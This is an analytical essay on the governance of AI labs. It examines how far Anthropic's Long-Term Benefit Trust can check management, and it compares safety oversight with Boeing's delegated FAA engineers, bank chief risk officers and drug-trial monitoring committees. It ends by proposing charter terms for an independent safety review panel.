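On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority as promised. Kreps's resignation in May ended that majority after less than seven weeks.

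The trustees gave up the majority that their influence depends on by leaving Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. They weren't late by Anthropic's own timetable, though, and a careful search for a director takes time.

### What the founders' votes cover

Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast those votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all public investors combined on these matters.

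The founders can vote on shareholder proposals and on the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but not on the election of Class T directors.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes Class T directors |
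| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |

However, Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, said that a founder-controlled committee of the board can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). That leaves the trust with a free choice of three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders can elect, and it needs the fourth for a majority.

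Fried thought the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but didn't "fundamentally change the governance of the company". This seems about right if the founders can only reject a candidate, because the trustees can propose another. But each rejection would leave the seat empty for longer, and an empty seat helps management if the chief executive still breaks ties.

According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Google and Amazon each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Neither has ordinary votes, but this offers limited protection because investors can have leverage without them. Microsoft had plenty of leverage over OpenAI in November 2023 without a vote on its board, and Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon on cloud computing.

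### Working through a disputed release

Suppose that Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days and some of its testers think the safeguards are too weak.

Before the trustees can respond to a decision, they have to learn about it. The October certificate required the company to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A normal release probably wouldn't count as a transfer, since customers use the model while it stays on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. So the trustees might depend on a routine briefing or a call from an employee to learn about a release.

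Once the trustees know, they can speak to Dario Amodei the same day. The trust's role includes advising the leadership on major decisions, and he may well listen. If he doesn't, the trustees can turn to the directors they appointed. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The published accounts of Anthropic's prospectus don't mention a right for that committee to halt a release, so the decision would probably go to the full board.

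The trustees can't tell directors how to vote. Directors also have a duty to weigh shareholders' interests, so a director the trust appointed could decide in good faith to support the release. The table is based on the assumptions that the three other directors side with management and that the old tie-break still applies.

| State of the board | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directors; all four of the trust's want a delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
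| Seven directors; one of the trust's four sides with management | 3 | 4 | Release |
| One trust seat empty; the trust's other three want a delay | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |

In the second case, the trustees could remove the director who disagreed with them and elect somebody else. Removing a director might take a day or two, but finding a replacement could take months, as it did after Kreps left. The new director would have to understand the dispute, have no conflicts of interest and be willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company in the middle of it. The model would have been on sale for most of the search. The trustees could shorten the search a lot by keeping a candidate ready, but no public source suggests that they do.

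If the board ordered a delay and Amodei ignored it, the directors could dismiss him, but the trust itself could not. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told them it couldn't. The trustees can only act on the chief executive through the directors, which presumably helped reassure investors but also makes the trust slow.

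Delay would also put financial pressure on directors. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, or roughly $1.3 billion a week, and most of the cloud contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. But Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so a director who votes for a delay can at least point out that shareholders knew about this when they bought. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, told The New York Times that he expects it to choose safety over making money.

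The power to appoint directors is better suited to disagreements that develop over time. If the board approves several hasty releases in a year, the trustees can replace the directors who voted for them. Directors who expect this may be more careful, so the trust can influence decisions without removing anyone. This depends on the trustees following how individual directors vote, and on the directors believing that the trustees would act.

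### Can the trust veto anything?

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions as well as fill the board. If that blocking power covered model releases, the trustees could stop one without persuading or replacing any directors.

The certificate supports a much narrower claim. In October, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, so the trustees could veto that way of removing their powers. They were also entitled to advance notice of some transactions, including the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. loops presumes that this notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors, which would make little sense if the trust could block the transactions itself.

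Other accounts describe the trust's power as control over the board. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, write that the trust controls who the directors are, and NDTV Profit reads the prospectus as saying that the trust's power works through the board's composition. Agreements that Anthropic hadn't published by October could contain other vetoes, perhaps over a merger, so the Journal may be right about some decisions. But there is no public evidence that the trustees can veto a model's release.

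### Who could take the trust's power away?

The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' agreement. They called this a "failsafe" and described the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". The failsafe is sensible because without it, five people with no financial stake could ruin a company and nobody could remove them. They wrote that the required supermajority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and commitment matters more.

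*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders couldn't tell how many stockholders this would take. The post also raised questions about a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. Stockholders might use this right to sue trustees who neglect their duties, or to threaten to sue trustees who apply them more strictly than the stockholders would like.

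A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported on a copy of the charter obtained from Delaware. It mainly found how large the votes to change the trust had to be. By October 2026 the certificate had changed, and loops could find no provision letting other shareholders override the trustees. The failsafe, if it still exists, must therefore be in the trust agreement. That agreement wasn't public at that point, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might commit the trust to appointing directors in certain ways.

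Anthropic's listing probably made investors less likely to revolt. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, the other shareholders can't reach it without them, because they hold only 49.9% of the votes. A fund manager who wants faster growth can sell the shares or complain, but can't dissolve the trust.

The founders are in a stronger position than the investors because, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees would vote with their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This could protect the trust, because the founders would need the support of people who may have joined Anthropic for its mission. But in 2023, OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with Altman against the board and threatened to resign. Anthropic's employees could back the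 founders with their votes, without making such a threat.

The balance changes again when the founders leave. The Class F share and the employees' Class E shares eventually expire together. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. In thezvi's view, the trust would run Anthropic from then on. He expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world, so the trust may be strongest only after the most important releases.

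Anthropic wrote in its filing that it chose this design because the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and because it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The founders are unusual controlling shareholders, since they left OpenAI over its direction and have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. But Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said that with this much voting power "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

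The trust has even weakened one ordinary check. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

### The pledge to pause

The clearest public case of Anthropic loosening a safety commitment is version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if a model became dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publishing plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

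Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. The officer, the senior employee in charge of carrying out the policy, also decided with the chief executive whether a model met its requirements, and the two had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. So the trustees had a right to hear about the change and comment on it, but not to refuse it. Their advice isn't public. Their appointees became a majority of the board only seven weeks after the new policy took effect.

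The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, who publicly defended the change. He argued that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that if careful developers paused and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is serious because if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause at Anthropic may achieve very little, and the company would have less money and influence to use for safety afterwards.

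But Kaplan could hardly act as a check on Anthropic's management, since he was part of it. Financial Express lists him with about 242 million shares, including some options and stock awards, which would be worth around $20 billion at the offering price of $83. If he gives away 80%, he keeps about $4 billion. He might have reached the same view if he owned no shares, but a recommendation to drop the pledge would have been more convincing from an officer with a smaller stake and no vote in Founder LLC.

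Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that would raise alarm. The new version also removed the promise to pause just as it was becoming hard to keep. Such a promise is easy to keep while models are harmless and a company has no close rivals. It was valuable because it was supposed to hold when those conditions changed, but the board could cancel it with a vote.

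Anthropic has kept the same position since. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. If the trustees disagreed, they could appoint directors who would restore the old pledge. There is no public sign that they have tried, and they may agree with Kaplan.

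## What has made internal checks bind in aviation, banking and medicine?

Anthropic's board could drop the pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. Aircraft makers, banks and drug companies also pay people whose job includes saying no, and some of these people are backed by an outside authority that the company can't overrule. This backing has sometimes been enough to stop a very expensive product, but it has also failed badly.

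### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner but doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers do some of the checking under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing has held an ODA since 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Boeing employees called unit members or authorized representatives confirm on the FAA's behalf that a design meets its requirements. Their sign-off has legal force, but Boeing pays them and decides whom to promote or lay off. The FAA appointed these engineers individually until 2009, when the ODA let Boeing choose them.

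In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter by DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the US House investigation of Boeing. People can feel pressure without giving in to it, so the 39% doesn't measure how many approvals were unsound. The 29% is arguably more worrying, because a regulator that relies on a company's employees needs them to report pressure.

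Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had asked the FAA at least twice to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, claiming that it operated only far outside normal flight. The House committee found that some authorized representatives hadn't told the FAA important information they had about the plane. According to AirInsight, representatives in some cases raised concerns inside Boeing, and the committee complained that these concerns never reached the FAA.

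FAA managers also overruled the agency's own specialists "at the behest of Boeing", according to the committee's final report, summarised in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*), so Boeing's defenders could call it partisan. But the FAA evidently had suspicions too, since it sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible pressure on unit members, according to Claims Journal (2020).

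Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law forbids supervisors at companies that make large airliners from interfering with unit members' work, such as by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties, and it sets civil penalties. It also requires the FAA to approve unit members individually, which takes back part of the authority the agency gave Boeing in 2009.

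The same law ordered an outside review. According to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024), the expert panel looked at every company with an ODA for large commercial aircraft and found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). Koenig (2024) reported that employees who check the company's planes still questioned whether they could raise problems safely.

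More than three years after Congress banned interference, the panel found fewer opportunities for it but still plenty of fear. A ban works best against a supervisor who shouts or threatens, and does much less to protect an engineer who gets a smaller raise than she expected. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

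The unit members' leverage comes mostly from the FAA's power to take the work back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX jets, and it only began returning some of that authority in September 2025. A company that wants to deliver planes on schedule has a strong reason to avoid losing that authority. But the threat depends on the FAA finding out what happened inside Boeing and being willing to act, and before the crashes it failed on both counts.

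### Chief risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer monitors risk across the bank and argues for limits on it. She works for the bank, not for a regulator, which makes her job more like that of a lab's head of safety. Regulators often specify her place in the organisation. Swiss rules, reproduced by KPMG, make the bank's governing body responsible for appointing and removing her. In 2012, Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* described a US rule under which the officer at a large bank reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

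The best-known evidence that a strong risk officer makes a bank safer comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They built an index of each bank's risk management from six measures:

- whether it has a chief risk officer
- whether she is an executive officer
- whether she is among the five best-paid executives
- how her pay, without stock and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay
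- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one.

The index is the weighted combination of these that best captures how the banks differ. It covers 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's index from 1995 to 2010 with its tail risk in the following year, measured as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days.

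That fall averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method, so its average loss on a very bad day was about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. This improvement is useful but modest, and it doesn't suggest that a risk officer can make a reckless bank safe.

The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one can't explain much of the difference between them by the end of the period. Even the banks that were about to lose enormous sums had one. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk during the financial crisis was associated mainly with the board's oversight.

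Whom the risk officer reports to may matter too. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied US banks' returns between July 2007 and December 2008. They started with 372 banks but could collect details of reporting lines for only 85 mostly larger ones, whose shares fell by 26% on average. Allowing for differences such as size and capital, shares did about 24 percentage points better in banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points worse in banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than in banks with neither reporting line.

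These effects are huge, but only seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could have changed the result. The outcome measured is also shareholder returns, which aren't quite the same as safety. Still, the result is plausible, because a chief executive who wants growth may filter what the board hears about risk.

Aebi and colleagues also found that having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, while each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but a committee that seldom meets probably isn't doing much. Banks with more independent boards did no better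 in the crisis, and in some tests they did worse.

### Did the risk officers make the banks safer?

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and make fewer dangerous loans, so the officer would look effective even if she changed nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli considered this possibility and found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in later years and didn't strengthen it more than other banks. This looks like a persistent difference in culture rather than firms learning to protect themselves.

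Ellul and Yerramilli tried to get around the problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that doesn't change. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since one bank's appetite for risk shouldn't determine what the others did. With both methods, stronger controls were still associated with lower tail risk. But a bank can become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year, and they concede that the effect of that caution is very hard to separate from the officer's. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable method available.

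The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test, because it forced banks to change their risk oversight whether or not they were cautious. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets (a threshold Congress later raised) had to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that didn't. They found no evidence that either change affected the risk a bank took.

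An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), did find strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, so other parts of the law may have worked. The test was also weaker for risk officers than for committees because, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) acknowledged, too few banks had assets near $50 billion to compare those just above that threshold with those just below it.

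These studies don't necessarily conflict. The index measures an officer's standing, while the law required only that somebody hold the job. A bank can obey by appointing someone traders ignore, and Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that banks appoint powerless risk managers to satisfy their supervisors. An AI lab ordered to have a safety committee could do the same.

Appointing a risk officer can even lead a bank to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that banks bought more of the new and complex derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. It argues that the officers had come to see their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk, so they took the bank closer to the permitted limit. Other managers may also have been less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk, according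 to the American Sociological Association. An engineer at an AI lab could easily take less care over a release for the same reason, knowing that the safety group will review it.

In banking, then, a direct line to an active board and protection from removal by the chief executive seem most likely to give the role force. The evidence for the direct line is suggestive, and none of these studies tests protection from removal.

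### Committees that watch clinical trials

In a large drug trial, some patients get the new drug and others get a placebo or an older treatment. Patients and their doctors normally don't know who is getting which, and the company shouldn't know how the groups compare until the end. A data monitoring committee has to check the unblinded data, meaning results broken down by treatment, during the trial in case the drug is killing people. The committee is usually a few doctors and a statistician, whom the company pays but doesn't employ. In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance advising companies to keep interim results from their own staff and to keep people with serious financial conflicts off the committee.

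The panel is formally advisory, since the company decides whether to stop the trial, but its advice is very hard to refuse. The company is like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, except that it has agreed to stay uninformed. If it ignored a warning, it would be giving patients a drug that its own experts had called dangerous, and it would have to explain this to the FDA, to hospital ethics boards and probably to a court.

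Committees work with stopping rules that the trial's planners write before any results come in, partly because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. If a committee looks five times and stops whenever the difference between the groups would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a drug that does nothing. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. It uses a score, z, which is the difference between the groups divided by the amount that chance would typically produce. With five evenly spaced looks, z has to reach about 4.56 at the first and 2.04 at the last. Planners often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

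A rule written in advance also protects committee members from the accusation that they chose the threshold because they dislike the drug, and it keeps the company from asking for a higher threshold after it sees the result.

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug on which it had spent about $800 million, in roughly 15,000 people. Half took torcetrapib with a statin and half took the statin alone. On 2 December the committee recommended stopping because 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. For two groups of equal size and fairly rare deaths, z is roughly the difference divided by the square root of the total:

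z = (82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) = 31 / 11.5 ≈ 2.7

Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Pfizer ended the trial the same day and abandoned the drug, two days after its chief executive had praised it to investors. The company didn't give up much by obeying the committee, because the FDA was never going to approve a cholesterol drug that raised the death rate. A licensing authority helps a committee by making the product worthless if the committee's warning is right.

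The safety committee for Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx let the trial continue despite a stronger statistical signal of harm than torcetrapib's. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people, mainly to see whether Vioxx caused fewer stomach injuries. NPR reported in 2006 that by November 1999 the committee had seen data showing that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The same formula gives a z of about 3.5, although the Vioxx count mixes deaths with other events. NPR also reported that the committee chair's household owned around $70,000 of Merck shares and that he took on paid consulting for the company around the time the trial ended.

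Nothing public shows that this affected his judgement, and the committee had a reasonable case for continuing the trial. Naproxen might have been protecting hearts rather than Vioxx harming them, and the trial did find fewer stomach injuries among people taking Vioxx. However, the members had no agreed plan for analysing heart problems and asked Merck for one only in December, so they had no threshold for deciding whether 79 cases against 41 was enough to stop the trial. They had to make a judgement call, which is when a chair's shares matter most. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those on a placebo.

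### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

The table compares the three roles with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has the strongest known written powers over releases of any safety body at an AI lab.

| Source of leverage | Boeing's unit members | Bank risk officers | Trial committees | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside authority | FAA certifies the plane and can take the checking back | Supervisors can penalise the bank | FDA decides whether anyone may sell the drug | Attorneys general can sue, but don't license models |
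| Protection for the person | Law bans interference; Boeing still sets pay | Varies; strongest where only the board can remove her | Members have careers elsewhere; the company may not hire them again | Foundation's board chooses members |
| Direct information | Members examine designs themselves | Depends on her staff and access to trading desks | Members see results the company can't | Mostly briefings from the company |
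| Rule fixed beforehand | Public certification standards | Capital rules and the bank's own risk limits | Stopping rules in the trial's plan | OpenAI's own framework, which it can revise |

The largest difference is that a lab in the United States needs no licence to release a model. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash, and Boeing couldn't get around the order by appealing to its customers. If a lab's management overrules its safety committee, the model can go on sale immediately, and anyone who wants to stop it has to find a legal reason. Some states now regulate the largest labs, but they don't approve each model. A reviewer at a lab therefore has to supply most of the pressure herself, whereas a clinical trial committee can rely on pressure from the FDA.

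AI labs also have no agreed thresholds. Pfizer and Merck count deaths the same way, and banks measure losses in dollars, but each AI company decides for itself what counts as a dangerous capability, which tests measure it and how good the safeguards have to be. Even OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds for severe harm. A committee can't hold a company to a threshold that the company set last year and may change before the next model.

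A good stopping rule for AI would be hard to write even if every lab wanted one. A drug trial committee can compare deaths among patients who took the drug with deaths among thousands of similar people who didn't. A lab could give a new model to a random tenth of its customers and compare how often they and other customers complained or lost data, but it would almost certainly learn nothing about the risk of a biological attack. Committees have to judge such risks from tests of what a model can do, and experts disagree about how to estimate harm from test scores.

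Blinding is also hard for AI labs to copy. Drug companies can stay ignorant of interim results because they aren't supposed to change the drug in the middle of a trial. Engineers at a lab need test results straight away to repair the safeguards and test again. Management will normally know at least as much as the committee, and sooner. A lab could probably come closest to blinding by having outsiders run some final tests and report to the committee and management at the same time, with the passing score agreed beforehand.

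## Which terms should a member secure before accepting the role?

No licensing authority backs a safety reviewer at a lab, so she depends heavily on what the company has agreed to in writing. The best time to ask for written terms is before she joins, while the company is still hoping to use her name.

### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources.

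The firmest advice concerns independence. A company can bind itself by contract to a body that is a separate legal entity. If the body is part of the company, making its decisions legally binding is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and management can disband it. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and a member's substantive decisions should never be grounds for removal. The body should choose its own later members, and its funding should come indirectly and cover several years at a time. Procedural rules also matter, because the body may be unable to decide anything if the quorum or required majority is too high.

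Schuett and colleagues do not recommend a single answer to many other questions, because they think no design suits every company. They leave open who should oversee a powerful ethics board, whether the board should appoint company directors, and whether it should coordinate the response to dangerous test results. They also say little about models that a company uses only internally.

Later proposals fill some of these gaps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent team inside each lab that could stop large training runs, releases and agents working outside a sealed test environment. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that labs copy several protections from Meta's Oversight Board. Both authors sit on that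 board, so they aren't neutral, but it has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta, and companies and candidates can learn from how its rules have worked.

### Evidence, timing and silence

Early access to evidence guards against late or filtered briefings. The charter of Meta's Oversight Board (2023) promises the board information that is "reasonably required", which leaves room to argue about what is reasonable. A safety reviewer would do better with a list of specific items, such as raw test results, testers' notes and incident logs, all due on the day the release team gets them. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can still hide an important fact in a long document, so she also needs the right to question staff privately. Exceptions for sensitive material may also grow until they cover most of the important evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and publishing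 every limit on access, which wouldn't prevent new exceptions but would make them visible.

If a committee's remit begins at release, a member can ask for authority over training and internal use too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an independent board that would make the final decision on using a system inside the company. Approving the public version isn't enough, because labs often internally run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains.

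A company could use the charter's definitions to get around this authority. If the charter covers training runs above 10^26 operations, the company could train a model with 9 × 10^25, stop, and later train it for just as long in a "separate" run. Counting all the computing that went into a model closes this gap, but the company may still propose a threshold that none of its planned models will reach. A candidate should ask which of last year's decisions the charter would have covered.

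A rule that nothing goes ahead without a vote stops a company from waiting out the review period. Some proposals have the opposite default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a plan for mandatory tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, under which developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. The tests would then constrain developers only if the centre had the capacity to finish on time. If members also have to vote by a fixed date, they can't filibuster, as OpenAI worried they might. The company's remaining option is to find members who will vote yes, so the rules on appointments matter.

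### Seats, money and speech

Fixed terms with removal only for cause protect a member who has just refused something. Oversight Board members serve up to three staggered three-year terms, and the trustees can't remove them over a content decision. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), removal also requires a breach of the code of conduct and the agreement of two-thirds of the other members. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the one-year terms at Anthropic's trust. A Lawfare proposal for an industry regulator goes further, with terms of more than four years and removal only by the regulator's own board.

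A company that can't remove members can still dilute their votes by adding new ones. If it enlarges a five-member panel to nine, the four new members need only one ally for a majority, so the charter should fix the number of seats. If the company makes the appointments, staggered terms protect the panel only briefly. On a panel of five with three-year terms, the company might fill two seats in the first year and two in the second, and would then have chosen four of the five members. This is a strong reason to let the panel choose its own successors.

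A guaranteed budget and staff help members check what management tells them, and prevent the company from withholding resources after a refusal. Meta's grants to the trust behind its Oversight Board are irrevocable, and Meta committed in the bylaws to at least six years of funding upfront, but it decides whether to fund the board after that. In spring 2026, Platformer reported that Meta had considered withdrawing its support, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Meta then added $13 million to fund the board through 2028, on top of its 2024 commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Members may well become more cautious as a renewal approaches. The company could reduce this pressure by paying in another year's money every year, so that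 the panel always has three years of funding.

A member whose pay doesn't depend on the share price has one less reason to approve a lucrative model. The Oversight Board charter also forbids tying members' pay to their decisions. A lab could still offer a consulting contract, or a good job once the term ends, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before a supervisor can join the lab's payroll. They would also pay supervisors from a fund shared by participating labs, so that no lab can stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. An employee can't easily avoid owning shares, but she could ask for more of her pay in cash, and for her stock to keep vesting if the company dismisses her after she refuses approval.

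The right to publish dissent keeps a company from presenting a divided vote as unanimous approval. The Oversight Board includes dissenting views in its decisions, but its members may issue only joint statements, and it doesn't name the panel members who decided a case. A lab reviewer may want to sign her dissent, since her reputation is part of her leverage. The company's obvious response is to call everything in the dissent confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let secrecy cover a record's contents but never its existence. Under that rule, the public would at least learn that, say, two of five members had objected, even if the biological details stayed secret.

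The last term is that nobody can amend the charter without the body's consent. Changing the charter of Meta's Oversight Board requires a majority of the board, a majority of the trustees and Meta's agreement. But Meta writes the content policies that the board applies. In January 2025 Meta began to dismantle its US fact-checking and ease its rules on subjects such as immigration, and in April the board rebuked it for acting "hastily", CNA reports. The charter's consent rule did not prevent these changes, so a lab reviewer needs the same protection for the safety framework she applies, at least against revisions that loosen it. She would also want a clause on what happens if the company restructures or moves the work to a subsidiary.

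### A charter for five members

An invented charter shows how some of these terms work together. An outside panel has five members and a secretary who works for the panel. The company must send it a complete file, including every test on an agreed list, before training a large model, using it internally or releasing it. The main rules are:

- Once the file is complete, the panel has ten working days to vote.
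- Approval takes three votes out of five seats, however many members attend.
- Four votes can override the timetable or excuse a missing test.
- If a member doesn't vote in time, a stand-in chosen in advance has three more working days.
- Without enough votes, the model stays where it is.
- The company can always restrict or withdraw a model without asking.

The number of votes needed to approve a model should depend on how many seats the committee has, not how many members attend. If three members made a quorum and a majority of those present could decide, two people could approve a model. Counting all seats also gives the company a reason to fill vacancies quickly.

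In the first case, an urgent release, the company learns on Monday morning that criminals have found a way past the safeguards of a model already on sale. It has a new version that fixes the fault and wants to release it by Wednesday. The company can switch off the dangerous features on Monday without a vote, so customers lose those features but the panel doesn't delay the emergency response. Four members can then approve the new version for ten working days while the full review continues. They can't do this for a model whose weights the company plans to publish, because nobody could take those back. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for potentially irreversible ones.

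In the second case, the company submits a model without its biology results because a contractor is late, and supplies them eight working days later. Under the charter, the panel still gets the full ten days to read these results, which come from the most important test. It would have had two days if the ten had run from the original submission.

| Case | Deadline | Who acts | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
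| Urgent release | Monday, 10 a.m. | Company asks for an urgent vote and sends its test results | The ordinary review applies |
| | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Chair calls a meeting | Any two members can call it |
| | Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Four members approve a temporary release | The new version stays unreleased |
| | Ten working days later | Three members approve the full file | Temporary approval ends and the company withdraws the model |
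| Missing data | Day 1 | Secretary lists the missing tests | The file still counts as incomplete |
| | No deadline; here, day 8 | Company supplies the results, or asks four members to excuse them | The model waits |
| | Day 18 | Panel votes | Stand-ins vote by day 21; otherwise there is no approval |

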